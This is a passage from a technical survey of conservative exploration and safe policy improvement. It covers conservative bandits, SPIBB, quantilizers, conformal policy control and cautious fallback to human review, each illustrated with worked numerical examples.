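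BudgetFirst, which Wu and colleagues analyse as a naive competitor, saves less because it relies on UCB's regret guarantee. If UCB's regret over the whole horizon is at most R with high probability, an opening phase of about R/(αμ₀) default rounds is enough. R is of order √(Kn · log(log(n)/δ)), where K is the number of alternatives and n the number of rounds. For one alternative, 10,000 rounds and δ = 5%, and with the unstated constant set to one, R is about 228 and the opening phase lasts about 3,800 rounds. Conservative UCB starts exploring in round ten and returns to the default only when it needs to.

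The opening phase also gets longer as the horizon grows. During this phase, BudgetFirst builds up enough budget to cover UCB's worst-case regret, even if the alternatives turn out to be easy to tell apart.

### The price of caution

Conservative UCB has regret of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a confidence-width term that grows only logarithmically with n. The first part is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the penalty for respecting the constraint. BudgetFirst, by contrast, multiplies the whole √n part by 1/(αμ₀).

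In the proof, the penalty comes from the default rounds needed to offset trials of the alternatives. If an alternative falls short of the best output by Δ, UCB tries it at most about 4L/Δ² times before dropping it. Those trials lower the calculated budget by at most about 6L/Δ. Each default round restores αμ₀, so the system needs on the order of L/(Δαμ₀) default rounds to offset those trials. Each of those rounds loses only the gap between the default and the best output. The penalty is therefore small if the default is nearly optimal and the alternatives are clearly worse, even for a strict α.

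No algorithm can avoid a penalty of this kind in every environment. Wu and colleagues prove that, provided the horizon is long enough, any algorithm that meets the constraint has expected regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2 in some environment. Conservative UCB matches this apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. The bound applies even to an algorithm that only has to meet the constraint in the final round, so checking less often does not improve the worst case. (They also prove a version of the budget rule for adversarial rewards, where the penalty is larger.)

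If the default's mean is unknown, the system also computes a confidence interval for it and uses the upper end to calculate the minimum. This raises a constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7 but doesn't change the bound's order. The change is small partly because a system that has used the default in at least 90% of rounds meets a 10% constraint whatever the default's mean is.

Wu and colleagues simulated a default with mean 0.5, one better output with mean 0.6 and three worse ones with mean 0.4. They first fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α, then fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon, averaging about 4,000 runs for each point. Conservative UCB's regret rose as the constraint tightened, but at α = 0.1 its average regret came close to UCB's at longer horizons. Knowing the default's mean made relatively little difference. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier method that limits losses only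 at the end of the horizon, explored early, so it had very low expected regret but broke the constraint in early rounds.

In that simulation, the minimum at α = 0.1 is 0.45 per round. Trying one of the worse outputs actually lowers the budget by 0.05, which one default round restores. Conservative UCB still builds up its budget for nine rounds before the first trial, because the budget must cover an output that never succeeds.

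In their paper on bandits, Garcelon and colleagues gave one version of Conservative UCB the true budget, which no real system would know. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while the usual version's was much higher. Most of the extra regret in practice therefore came from loose estimates of the budget, not from the constraint itself.

The improved algorithm, CLUCB2, adds up the rewards that past trials earned and subtracts one margin for luck, instead of adding up a separate pessimistic estimate for each output. Random errors partly cancel in a sum, so the single margin is usually smaller than the separate margins combined. If the system has tried 16 outputs equally often, for example, it is roughly a quarter of their total. CLUCB2 also looks for another output that passes the safety check before it uses the default. Another version applies the constraint only at checkpoints,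 such as a manager's review every few days, and its regret approaches that of an unconstrained learner as the checkpoints become rarer.

The first of these improvements requires seeing every reward. A system that receives feedback on only one trial in ten cannot add up its total reward, but it can still use Conservative UCB's calculation, which counts each unreported trial at the lower bound for its output. This is valid only if unreported trials do about as well as reported ones. If satisfied users report more often than others, the system will overestimate its budget for exploration.

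### Sharing a budget across contexts

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the budget rule to systems that observe a context. Its method, CLUCB, assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features describing the context and the output. The weights are unknown but the same in every context, so feedback from one context also helps to predict rewards in others. Before using a candidate, CLUCB finds the weights compatible with the data that give the lowest total reward for its past and proposed trials. It uses the candidate only if the constraint holds under those weights.

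The number of default rounds has an upper limit that does not depend on the horizon, because the permitted loss grows in proportion to time, while the underlying learner's regret grows only with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors. The permitted loss therefore eventually exceeds the most the learner could still lose. However, the limit rises roughly with d². If 20 contexts have nothing in common, the model needs at least 20 features for B alone, and sharing a model brings no benefit.

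Sharing a model only partly solves the problem that default rounds teach little about other outputs. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that a learner that estimates the default's reward very accurately may still learn the weights only for the kinds of features the default uses.

CLUCB's constraint also adds up rewards over all contexts. This speeds up learning because each use of B in a context where it succeeds 80% of the time adds 0.26 to the budget, over four times as much as a default round. But the constraint does not control how losses are spread across contexts. In the example with 20 equally common contexts, the system could give one context an output that always failed. This would lose an average of 0.03 successes per round, half of the permitted 0.06, so it could continue forever without breaking the constraint. An operator who wants to protect the users in each context needs a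 separate budget for each, which takes longer to build where cases are rare.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions about rewards. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) mentions 2025 algorithms that explore by drawing plausible values at random, or that replace the weighted sum with more general reward models. The paper itself addresses systems that learn only which of two outputs a user prefers.

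Comparisons show only how much better one output is than another, so a lower bound on total reward may stay loose however many comparisons the system collects. Deb and colleagues prove that CLUCB's safety test, applied unchanged, can make regret grow in proportion to time. They therefore score each output by its probability of beating the best one available. This score depends only on differences between outputs, and it is 0.5 for the best output.

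The fallback also has to change, because showing the default next to itself would produce a random choice and no information. Deb and colleagues' algorithm pairs the default with the most informative of the promising outputs. Their constraint counts only the better output in each pair, so any pair that includes the default is safe. If the default has a score of 0.4 and α is 0.1, each such round adds at least 0.04 to the budget while the system keeps learning.

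In experiments on synthetic data, the constrained algorithms met the constraint in every round, while the unconstrained versions broke it early in nearly all settings. The approach suits an assistant that shows two answers and lets the user choose. It offers less protection to a user who reads only one, because the answer shown with the default may be poor.

### When actions have lasting effects

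In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation the system faces next, so returning to the default may not restore the budget straight away. If an experimental ordering rule has emptied a shop's shelves, the usual rule has to start from empty shelves. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) examine how to define the constraint in this setting.

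Garcelon and colleagues measure losses against the default using the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies that the system has run. They reject three other definitions. The first compares the policies' long-run average rewards, but a policy with a good long-run average may earn very little in its first steps. The second compares realised rewards, but even the optimal policy would sometimes break that constraint through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow with √t. The third averages over every way the learning process might have gone, but a system that goes through the process only once cannot estimate that average.

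The algorithm has to evaluate a policy before running it for a whole episode, without knowing how long the episode will last. It therefore lets each episode run at most one step longer than the one before, which limits the possible loss. It was tested on an inventory problem in which the default earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 simulated runs of 70,000 steps, the algorithm always met the constraint. The unconstrained learner violated it in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

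In a continuing task like this one, the number of steps that use the default policy can grow with √T, where T is the total number of steps. If the task restarts after a fixed number of steps, the number of episodes that use the default grows only logarithmically, because each of them begins in the state for which the default's value is known.

Both versions need a model of how actions change the environment, which is hard to build for large problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by estimating a new policy's performance from past episodes, reweighted by how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. The estimate is useful only if the new policy resembles policies the system has already run, but the method works with continuous actions, and Daoudi and colleagues adapt it to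 neural networks.

### Which losses the constraint rules out

A constraint on cumulative expected reward permits a bad episode if earlier reward offsets it. After 900 default rounds in the running example, the budget is 54. Each failure uses 0.54 of it, so the system could then fail 100 users in a row and still meet the cumulative minimum in every round. That may be acceptable to a company watching its revenue, but those 100 users would get no benefit from the earlier rounds. A budget accumulated under old conditions may also be a poor guide to how much loss is acceptable now.

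*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires every episode to have an expected reward above a minimum. Its example is a robot that must not damage itself while learning to walk. Surplus reward from earlier episodes cannot offset a later shortfall, so the paper's StepMix algorithm mixes the default policy with an experimental one within each episode. It increases the experimental policy's share as its lower bound on the mixture's reward improves.

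In the running example, where each episode is a single choice, the system could give an untested B with probability 0.1, since the default would still provide the required 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 even if B earned nothing. If B's lower bound rose to 0.30, the probability could rise to 0.2, and if the bound reached 0.54, the system could use B every time. Experiments start in the first round and never come in long runs. One user in ten still gets the untested output, as under the cumulative rule. The guarantee applies to the expected reward before the random draw, so it does not protect a user who is given B.

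The stricter per-episode constraint adds more regret than a cumulative one. Let c be the loss per episode that the operator tolerates and Δ₀ the gap between the default and the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the added regret is proportional to Δ₀/(c(c + Δ₀)) for the best cumulative method that Li and colleagues cite, and to Δ₀/c² for their per-episode method. The per-episode penalty is therefore 1 + Δ₀/c times as large. If Δ₀ = 0.05, that factor is about 1.8 when c = 0.06 and 6 when c = 0.01.

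Recent work applies the same idea to every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the default's, which the learner knows. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the requirement to the average reward across a network of learners that choose an action together, so a learner whose local conditions are unusual may still fall below the minimum in any round.

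A firm with debts to pay cares about realised reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) presents GenCB, a method that keeps actual earnings above the minimum with certainty. GenCB allows a trial only if earnings would stay above the minimum even if that trial earned nothing. In the running example, a successful trial would add 0.46 to GenCB's budget at once, whereas Conservative UCB would still count it as zero. GenCB's extra regret does not grow with the horizon.

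The result is compatible with the argument that no one can guarantee realised rewards, because Du and colleagues assume a default with a known constant reward, like interest on a bank deposit. The default's reward can also be random if it has a known positive minimum. A default that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise earns nothing has no such minimum, and it would break the constraint in the first round with probability 0.4. GenCB also has to see every reward, so it is a poor fit for sparse feedback.

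Constraints that allow a fixed percentage loss let the total loss grow with use. If the allowed loss is 0.06 successes per round, the system may lose 600 successes over 10,000 rounds and 60,000 over a million. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) instead limits the expected total loss against the default to logarithmic growth. The paper studies actions made up of several components, such as the roads on a route, where the system observes the loss on each component it uses.

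The guarantee from Hu and colleagues requires the default to use every component with some positive probability. A default that alternates between the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} reveals enough to evaluate {1, 3}, which it never chooses, so default rounds also serve as exploration. Without this coverage, they show, a learner with such a tight limit can be forced to miss nearly all the available improvement. A default that always gives A fails the condition, but would meet it if changed to give B to a small, fixed share of users. The operator would then have to accept those users' results as part of the default.

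The default may also be unavailable during the experiment, as in *SHPRR* (2026), where a learner must find the best of several new outputs. The learner's total realised shortfall against the default's mean must stay within a fixed budget after every trial. Because the learner can't fall back on the default, it can recover losses only when a new output happens to earn more than that mean.

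## Limiting how far a policy may depart from the default

A conservative bandit tries new outputs on users and returns to the default when its budget runs low. Some systems cannot experiment like this. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of software that runs on many devices and is hard to patch, and of crop management and clinical tests, where a decision may take years to show its effect. The operator of such a system has only a log of what happened under the default, and must use it to judge a new policy before release.

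### Judging a new policy from the default's log

*Importance weighting* estimates how a new policy would have performed by changing how much each logged case counts. Write π₀(a | x) for the probability that the default takes action a in context x, π(a | x) for the new policy's probability, and y for the reward. Then

average reward under π = average over the default's log of [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · y.

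The ratio in brackets is the case's weight. Because the default takes action a with probability π₀(a | x), multiplying by the weight replaces that probability with π(a | x). The calculation needs no model of how rewards arise, but the default must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take.

Suppose the default in the 20-context example gives B to a random 5% of cases instead of always giving A, and the log holds 1,000 cases with reported outcomes. The new policy gives B in the five contexts where B does better and A elsewhere. Its true success rate is 0.65, compared with 0.595 for this default. About 250 of the logged cases come from the five contexts, but only 12 or 13 received B. Each of these 12 or 13 cases has a weight of 20, and the rest of the 250 have a weight of zero.

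The resulting estimate is right on average, but its standard error is 0.064, larger than the improvement it is meant to detect. Outcomes from 1,000 users of the new policy would give a standard error of 0.015. The log would need about 18,000 reports to match that.

This problem gets worse as the action gets rarer. If the default gave B to only 1% of cases, the standard error would be 0.14, and there would be an 8% chance that the log contained no use of B in the five contexts. Those contexts would then contribute nothing to the estimate, which would be about 0.45 and make a good policy look very poor.

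In a task with several steps, an episode's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the default takes the new policy's preferred action half the time at each of ten steps, only one logged episode in 1,024 follows the new policy throughout, and that episode has a weight of 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data importance-weighting methods need can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

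Daoudi and colleagues reduce the variance by capping the weights, which adds some bias. In the example where B goes to 5% of cases, a cap of 10 lowers the standard error from 0.064 to 0.034, but it also lowers the average estimate from 0.65 to 0.55, so the better policy looks worse than the default. This error is at least cautious, since it favors keeping the default. But if the log records harms instead of successes, the same cap makes a new policy look safer than it is.

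### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

An operator will usually compare several candidate policies and pick the one with the highest estimate. The winning estimate is then biased upward, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own, because a candidate is more likely to win if its error is favourable. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect as the *optimizer's curse*, a name given by Smith and Winkler (2006).

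If ten policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two policies and 2.5 for a hundred. For example, if ten policies all succeed 60% of the time and each estimate has a standard error of 0.064, the highest estimate will be about 70% on average. Policies evaluated on the same log share some of their errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

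Confidence bounds calculated one policy at a time have the same problem. If each of ten independent bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. The operator is then likely to pick a policy whose bound is wrong.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimate tends to overstate its value, and importance weighting makes this worse because the candidates furthest from the default have the noisiest estimates. Suppose nine candidates close to the default have standard errors of 0.01, and a tenth far from it has a standard error of 0.14. If all ten are equally good, the tenth has the highest estimate about 46% of the time, and when it does, that estimate is about 0.12 too high on average. The usual remedy is to choose the policy on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. This removes the selection bias, but each part of a sparse log may be too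 small to be useful.

The remaining methods restrict the candidates themselves, so that the search never reaches policies about which the log has little to offer.

### Copying the default where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. If an action's count in a situation is below a threshold, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the default. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

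Here is how this works in one context with three outputs and a threshold of ten reports:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default's probability | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| Reported successes | 42 of 70 | 17 of 24 | 5 of 6 |
| Policy that follows the best average | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| SPIBB | 0% | 94% | 6% |

C has the best record, but six reports are too few, so SPIBB leaves it at 6%. B has enough reports to replace A. In tasks with several steps, an action's estimated value also includes later rewards. The algorithm therefore builds a model of the environment from the log and alternates between evaluating its policy in that model and improving the policy under the same restriction.

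A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy take a rare action less often than the default does, but never more often. If C had succeeded only once in six attempts, the original SPIBB would still use it 6% of the time, while the variant would drop it. The variant has no proof of safety, but in Laroche and colleagues' experiments it was safer than the original and performed better in most scenarios. They suspect that the original may be preferable when a system collects further batches of data, because it keeps trying the rare actions.

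The proof for the original method says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the default by no more than

(4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SK · 2^S / δ)) − the improvement estimated in the model.

Here N is the threshold, S the number of situations, K the number of actions, V the largest possible return, and γ a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count. The first term, a margin for estimation error, grows in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is much slower than exponential growth.

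The margin is still very large at practical settings. One of the paper's test problems is a 5 × 5 grid with four moves and γ = 0.95. For a problem of that size, with δ = 5% and a threshold of ten, the margin is about 181V, although two policies can differ by at most 2V. Reducing the margin to 0.1V would require a threshold of about 33 million. A follow-up paper, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), nevertheless used ten in its experiments because that seemed to be the best compromise. The formula shows what makes the problem harder, but the support for a threshold as low as ten comes from experiments.

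The evidence for SPIBB is fairly strong on small simulated problems. Laroche and colleagues ran 100,000 trials per environment, each time training a policy on a randomly generated dataset. They measured average performance across all runs and across the worst 1%, where an unsafe method's failures would show. SPIBB did better than the existing methods on both measures. For problems with too many situations to count individually, they used approximate counts and trained a neural network on a navigation task.

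With sparse feedback, SPIBB may keep the default in most contexts for a long time. If the default gives B to 5% of cases, a context needs about 200 reports before ten of them concern B, so 20 contexts need about 4,000 reports. At Cider Chat's rating rate of 0.6%, collecting that many would take roughly 670,000 cases.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* applies a similar idea to systems that can keep learning after release. Its method, SOOPER, explores using an optimistic model of the environment and returns to a conservative policy when a pessimistic prediction indicates that this is necessary. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout learning and eventually approaches the best policy.

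### Sampling from the best part of the default

SPIBB needs a record of the outcomes that matter, but some harms never appear in the reward. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduces the *quantilizer*, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop.

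A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by estimated reward, instead of taking the action with the highest estimate. The base distribution could be, for example, the actions a default policy would take. With q = 0.01, one could draw 10,000 actions from the default, keep the 100 with the highest estimated reward and pick one of those at random.

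The limit on harm has a short proof. Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability and c(a) the action's cost, which must not be negative. Actions in the top fraction have their probability multiplied by 1/q, and all others drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its share.) So Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action, and therefore

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a) · c(a).

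A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one base action in 10,000 causes harm, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes harm in at most one decision in 100 on average. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful actions rank in the top 1%. A system that always took the top-ranked action would cause harm every time if that action were harmful.

The proof doesn't require anyone to measure the cost or know what it is, but the cost can't be negative. If large benefits could cancel large harms under the base distribution, the average cost might be zero even though the top fraction contained only harms. The bound also depends on the base distribution's rate of harm, so a more harmful default gives a weaker bound.

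Reducing q brings diminishing returns. If estimated rewards under the default follow a normal distribution, the top 10% of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Each tenfold reduction in q raises the limit on harm tenfold but adds less estimated reward than the one before. The gain in true reward may be smaller still, because overestimated actions are concentrated at the top of the ranking.

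The proof applies to successes as well as harms. If the default solves a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. A quantilizer therefore suits tasks that the default sometimes does reasonably well, and is of little use for tasks that require something the default almost never does.

Quantilizing each decision separately weakens the protection on long tasks. Over three decisions with q = 0.01, a particular harmful sequence can become a million times as likely as under the default. Ranking whole plans and drawing once from the top 1% limits the factor to 100, but requires a good way to estimate each plan's value.

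### Setting the cap from data

The operator of a quantilizer has to choose q without knowing how much harm will result. Prinster and colleagues instead have the operator set an acceptable level of harm, then use logged outcomes to work out how far the policy may depart from the default.

Their method builds on *conformal risk control*, which sets a single threshold that keeps the expected loss at or below a target α. Suppose a system removes doubtful claims from its answers, and an answer counts as a failure if any false claim remains. Raising the confidence threshold can only remove more claims, so it can never turn a success into a failure. With 99 checked answers and a target of 5%, the method uses the lowest threshold that leaves at most four failures. The next answer brings the total to 100 and is equally likely to be any one of them. Because its outcome is unknown, the method counts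 it as a failure, which makes at most five failures in 100.

*Conformal policy control* puts the adjustable threshold on the policy. It starts with a default π₀ whose risk is acceptable and a policy π that someone has optimized for reward, by whatever means. For a cap β, it gives each action a probability proportional to

min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

The result is the default policy when β is very small, because the cap applies to every action, and the optimized policy when β is very large, because the cap applies to none.

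Suppose the default gives A in 90% of cases, B in 9% and C in 1%, while the optimized policy would give A in 10%, B in 50% and C in 40%. In 1,000 logged cases, A caused harm in 9 of 900, B in 2 of 90 and C in 3 of 10. The operator accepts harm in up to 5% of cases.

| Cap β | A | B | C | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 3.48% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 4.30% |
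| 4 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 4.96% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% | 8% | 5.12% |
| 40 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 16.55% |

The last column comes from importance weighting. At β = 4, each A case has a relative weight of 0.11, and each B or C case has a weight of 4, because the cap lowers B's ratio from 5.6 and C's from 40. The weights add up to 500, of which 21 belong to harmful cases. The method then adds one imaginary harmful case with the largest weight, 4, to stand for the next user, so the estimate is 25/504, or 4.96%. The search starts at the top of the table, stops at β = 5, where the estimate first exceeds 5%, and keeps β = 4.

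The direction of the search matters because risk need not rise steadily with β. A looser cap might shift probability to a safer action, or a risk estimate might dip by chance. Standard conformal risk control searches from aggressive to safe settings and stops at the first one that passes, which may have passed by chance. Prinster and colleagues search from safe to aggressive and require every smaller cap on the grid to pass too. This limits selection bias because the search can't skip a failed setting to reach a looser one that passes only by chance.

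To use the capped policy, the system can draw an action from the optimized policy, accept it with probability min(1, β · π₀/π), and repeat until it accepts one. At β = 4, it always accepts A, accepts B 72% of the time and C 10% of the time, and needs two draws on average. This method, called *rejection sampling*, works for a language model because the system only has to compare the two policies' probabilities for the answer it has drawn, without listing every possible answer. For caps below 1, drawing from the default and accepting with probability min(1, π/(β · π₀)) rejects fewer draws.

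The method automatically becomes more cautious when data is scarce. With only 100 logged cases and the same proportions, the imaginary harmful case would matter ten times as much. The largest cap that passes would fall from about 4.2 to about 0.42, and the system would give A in 70% of cases.

### What the guarantee covers

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss in the next case is at most

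α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is now the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms and on average, when one case in the calibration data is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%.

The size of ε depends heavily on the rare actions. If one of the three harmful C cases had turned out harmless, the largest passing cap in the example would have been 7.3 instead of 4.2. Few cases have that much influence, and ε is an average, but when a log has only a handful of reports on the riskiest action, the cap is less stable and the guarantee is weaker.

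The proof assumes that the default's true risk is at most α, that losses have a known upper limit, and that each policy gives some probability to every action the others might take. Mixing a small share of the default into the optimized policy can ensure this last condition. The default must also pass the calibration test, and only the policy may change between the log and deployment (see the section on changing environments). The exact weights require too much computation when the log comes from several past policies, so the method treats those policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples. The theorem covers only the exact weights.

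The guarantee also holds only on average over contexts and possible logs. Suppose C causes harm 30% of the time. In about 3% of logs with ten C cases, none of the ten would be harmful. The search would then accept a cap of nearly 40 and release a policy that harms about 13% of users. The theorem still holds because other logs lead to more cautious policies, which lower the average.

Prinster and colleagues contrast this with *Seldonian algorithms*, which aim for a policy that meets its constraint with high probability and return no policy if the evidence is too weak. These algorithms protect better against logged data that happens to be unrepresentative, but they usually yield less improvement. They also can't make an unsafe policy supplied by someone else acceptable, whereas a cap can be tightened until that policy's estimated risk is low enough.

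### Tests on answers, data selection and sequence design

The first experiment in *Conformal Policy Control* used 4,851 medical questions from four collections, answered by an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Another model had split the answers into separate claims, and the system removed claims below a confidence threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this loss by removing true claims. If one of four claims is false, the loss is 25%, and removing a true claim raises it to 33%.

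Prinster and colleagues used 70% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. Their safe-to-aggressive search kept the average share of false claims at or below the target for all 20 targets between 0.5% and 10%. It also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. The experiment tests only the search, because the threshold filters claims without changing a policy. The labels for whether each claim agreed with a reference answer came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, so any labeling mistakes carry over into the results.

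In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to add to its training data. The three datasets described robot arm movements (8,192 records), aircraft noise (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The learner started with 48 records and made ten further choices, favouring records its model was uncertain about. Prinster and colleagues had set an artificial constraint that unusual records were more likely to break, so favouring uncertain records led the learner towards violations. The method kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without the cap.

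The initial calibration set had only about ten records. If all the weights were equal, the imaginary failure alone would add about 9 percentage points to the estimate, using nearly half of a 20% allowance before the method counted any real violations. A 5% target would have been impossible to meet at the start.

The third experiment used a language model with 14 million parameters to design sequences of 32 symbols. The task imitates protein design, in which some sequences can't be made. The default learned from about 100,000 sequences produced by an earlier search, and the optimized policy then trained on its own results for 20 rounds. Without a cap, the share of unusable sequences soon rose above 80%. Adding the cap let Prinster and colleagues control that share by changing α. At targets above 60%, the capped policy found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because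 fewer of its attempts were unusable.

A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure uses up one simulated test. It would be too high if failures harmed users, and the experiment doesn't show that caution improves performance at the low targets needed in that case. In another test, on a two-dimensional optimization problem with a 40% target, the capped method stayed well below the target at all three settings of the underlying optimizer, while the uncapped version exceeded it. The capped method's reward was similar or better.

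### The same ratio under two guarantees

Quantilizers and conformal policy control both limit the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the default. The largest possible ratio is 1/q for a quantilizer and β/ψ for the capped policy, where ψ is the sum of the capped probabilities before they are scaled to add up to 1. In the example with β = 4, ψ is 0.5 and the largest ratio is 8, so B rises from 9% to 72% and C from 1% to 8%. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 has the same limit. SPIBB has no such limit for well-tested actions and could raise one from 1% to 100% if the log were large enough.

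The two methods use the ratio differently. In the example, the default causes harm in 1.4% of logged cases, so the quantilizer's argument limits harm to at most 8 × 1.4% = 11.2% at β = 4. To guarantee 5% by that argument alone, the operator would have to keep the ratio below 3.6 (β of about 0.56). Calibration permits a cap of 4.2 because, in the log, most of the added probability goes to B, which is rarely harmful.

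That advantage applies only to the harm the log records. Suppose the outputs can also cause a harm nobody tracks, and the default causes it once in 10,000 cases. Calibration has no data on this harm, but the ratio β/ψ still limits it to 8 in 10,000 at β = 4. The limit also holds within each context, given that context's ratio and the default's rate of harm there, whereas the calibrated 5% is an average over all contexts. An operator using conformal policy control could set a maximum for β/ψ in advance, based on the worst unrecorded harm the default might plausibly cause, and let calibration choose any cap that keeps the ratio below that maximum.

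## Falling back in unfamiliar contexts

An operator can count reports or calibrate a cap only for contexts that resemble those in the log. Suppose a 21st context is added to the 20-context example, with no reports on either output. Partial pooling would give B its population average of 50% there and keep A. That is sensible if the new context comes from the same population as the other 20. Otherwise, neither B's 50% nor A's 60% is a reliable estimate, because both come from different kinds of contexts. It may then be better for the system to hand the case to someone who knows what to do.

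### When to hand a case over

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. Under *Chow's rule*, a system hands a case over when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of handing over. If a wrong output costs L, a right one costs nothing, handing over costs c, and the system is right with probability p, it should hand over when

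(1 − p) · L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

If a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and a human review carries a loss of 1, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. At 85% confidence, answering has an expected loss of 1.5, so the system should call the reviewer. If the reviewer is also wrong 3% of the time, the expected loss from review rises to 1.3 and the confidence threshold drops to 87%.

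All of this depends on p being accurate. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence in each of 1,000 cases, of which 50 are unfamiliar. It is right in 920 of the 950 familiar cases and 30 of the 50 unfamiliar ones. That is 95% overall, so a calibration check on all 1,000 together would show no problem. Yet the system answers all the unfamiliar cases and loses 200 on them, when handing them over would have meant a loss of 50. Raising the threshold above 95% wouldn't help, because the system would then hand over every case and lose 1,000, twice what it loses by answering them all.

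### Caution from disagreement between models

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) sets up a simple test of whether a system recognizes that a case is unfamiliar. The system receives an image of a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which can be read as asking for help, always earns 0.25, so guessing makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 25%. After training on 60,000 digits, the system receives pictures of clothing.

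In the 2021 preprint of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' journal article (2025), a single neural network asked for help with fewer than 2% of the clothing images. It had learned to predict the reward for each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. With ten digits to choose from, it would pick a digit instead of asking for help if its prediction for just one of them was too high.

The paper's remedy is to train 2,000 networks on the same digits, each with a different random starting point and order of examples. The networks agree on familiar digits but disagree on a boot, because training didn't constrain their predictions for it. Suppose four of them predict rewards of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for calling the boot a 7. The average is 0.30, which is higher than the 0.25 that all four predict for asking for help, but the worst prediction is 0. They all predict 0.25 for asking for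 help because that reward never varied in training.

A *k-of-N policy* uses this disagreement. The algorithm draws N networks at random, finds the k under which the current policy gets the lowest reward, adjusts the policy to do better under those k, and repeats with a new draw. If k equals N, this produces an ordinary policy that maximises the average reward. If k is 1 and N is large, the policy is optimised for something close to the worst case. The table gives the share of images for which the system asked for help.

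| Images | Single network | 1-of-20, separate policy for each image | 1-of-20, one policy for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | almost never | 2% | almost never |
| Clothing | about 2% | 89% | 29% |
| Letters | about 1% | 68% | 6% |

Caution reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar images, where every policy stayed between 96% and 99% accurate. The difference between the last two columns comes from how the algorithm picks the worst networks. For a policy that covers all images, it picks the networks that are worst on average, and these may be harmless on a given image. A system would therefore have to rerun the optimisation for each new case to get the higher figures.

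When the most cautious policy did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, such as o, s or z. Disagreement between networks reveals that an input looks unlike the training data. It cannot reveal that a familiar-looking input means something else. (The section on adversaries covers inputs that someone has made to look familiar on purpose.)

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also made the safe action harder to find. In one version, the help action gave a small reward when a signal in the image showed that help was available, and was the worst choice otherwise. The cautious policies, which had not been told which actions were safe, often chose help on images of clothing when the signal was on. When it was off, they never chose help and instead named low digits, because a wrong low digit carried a smaller penalty than a wrong high one.

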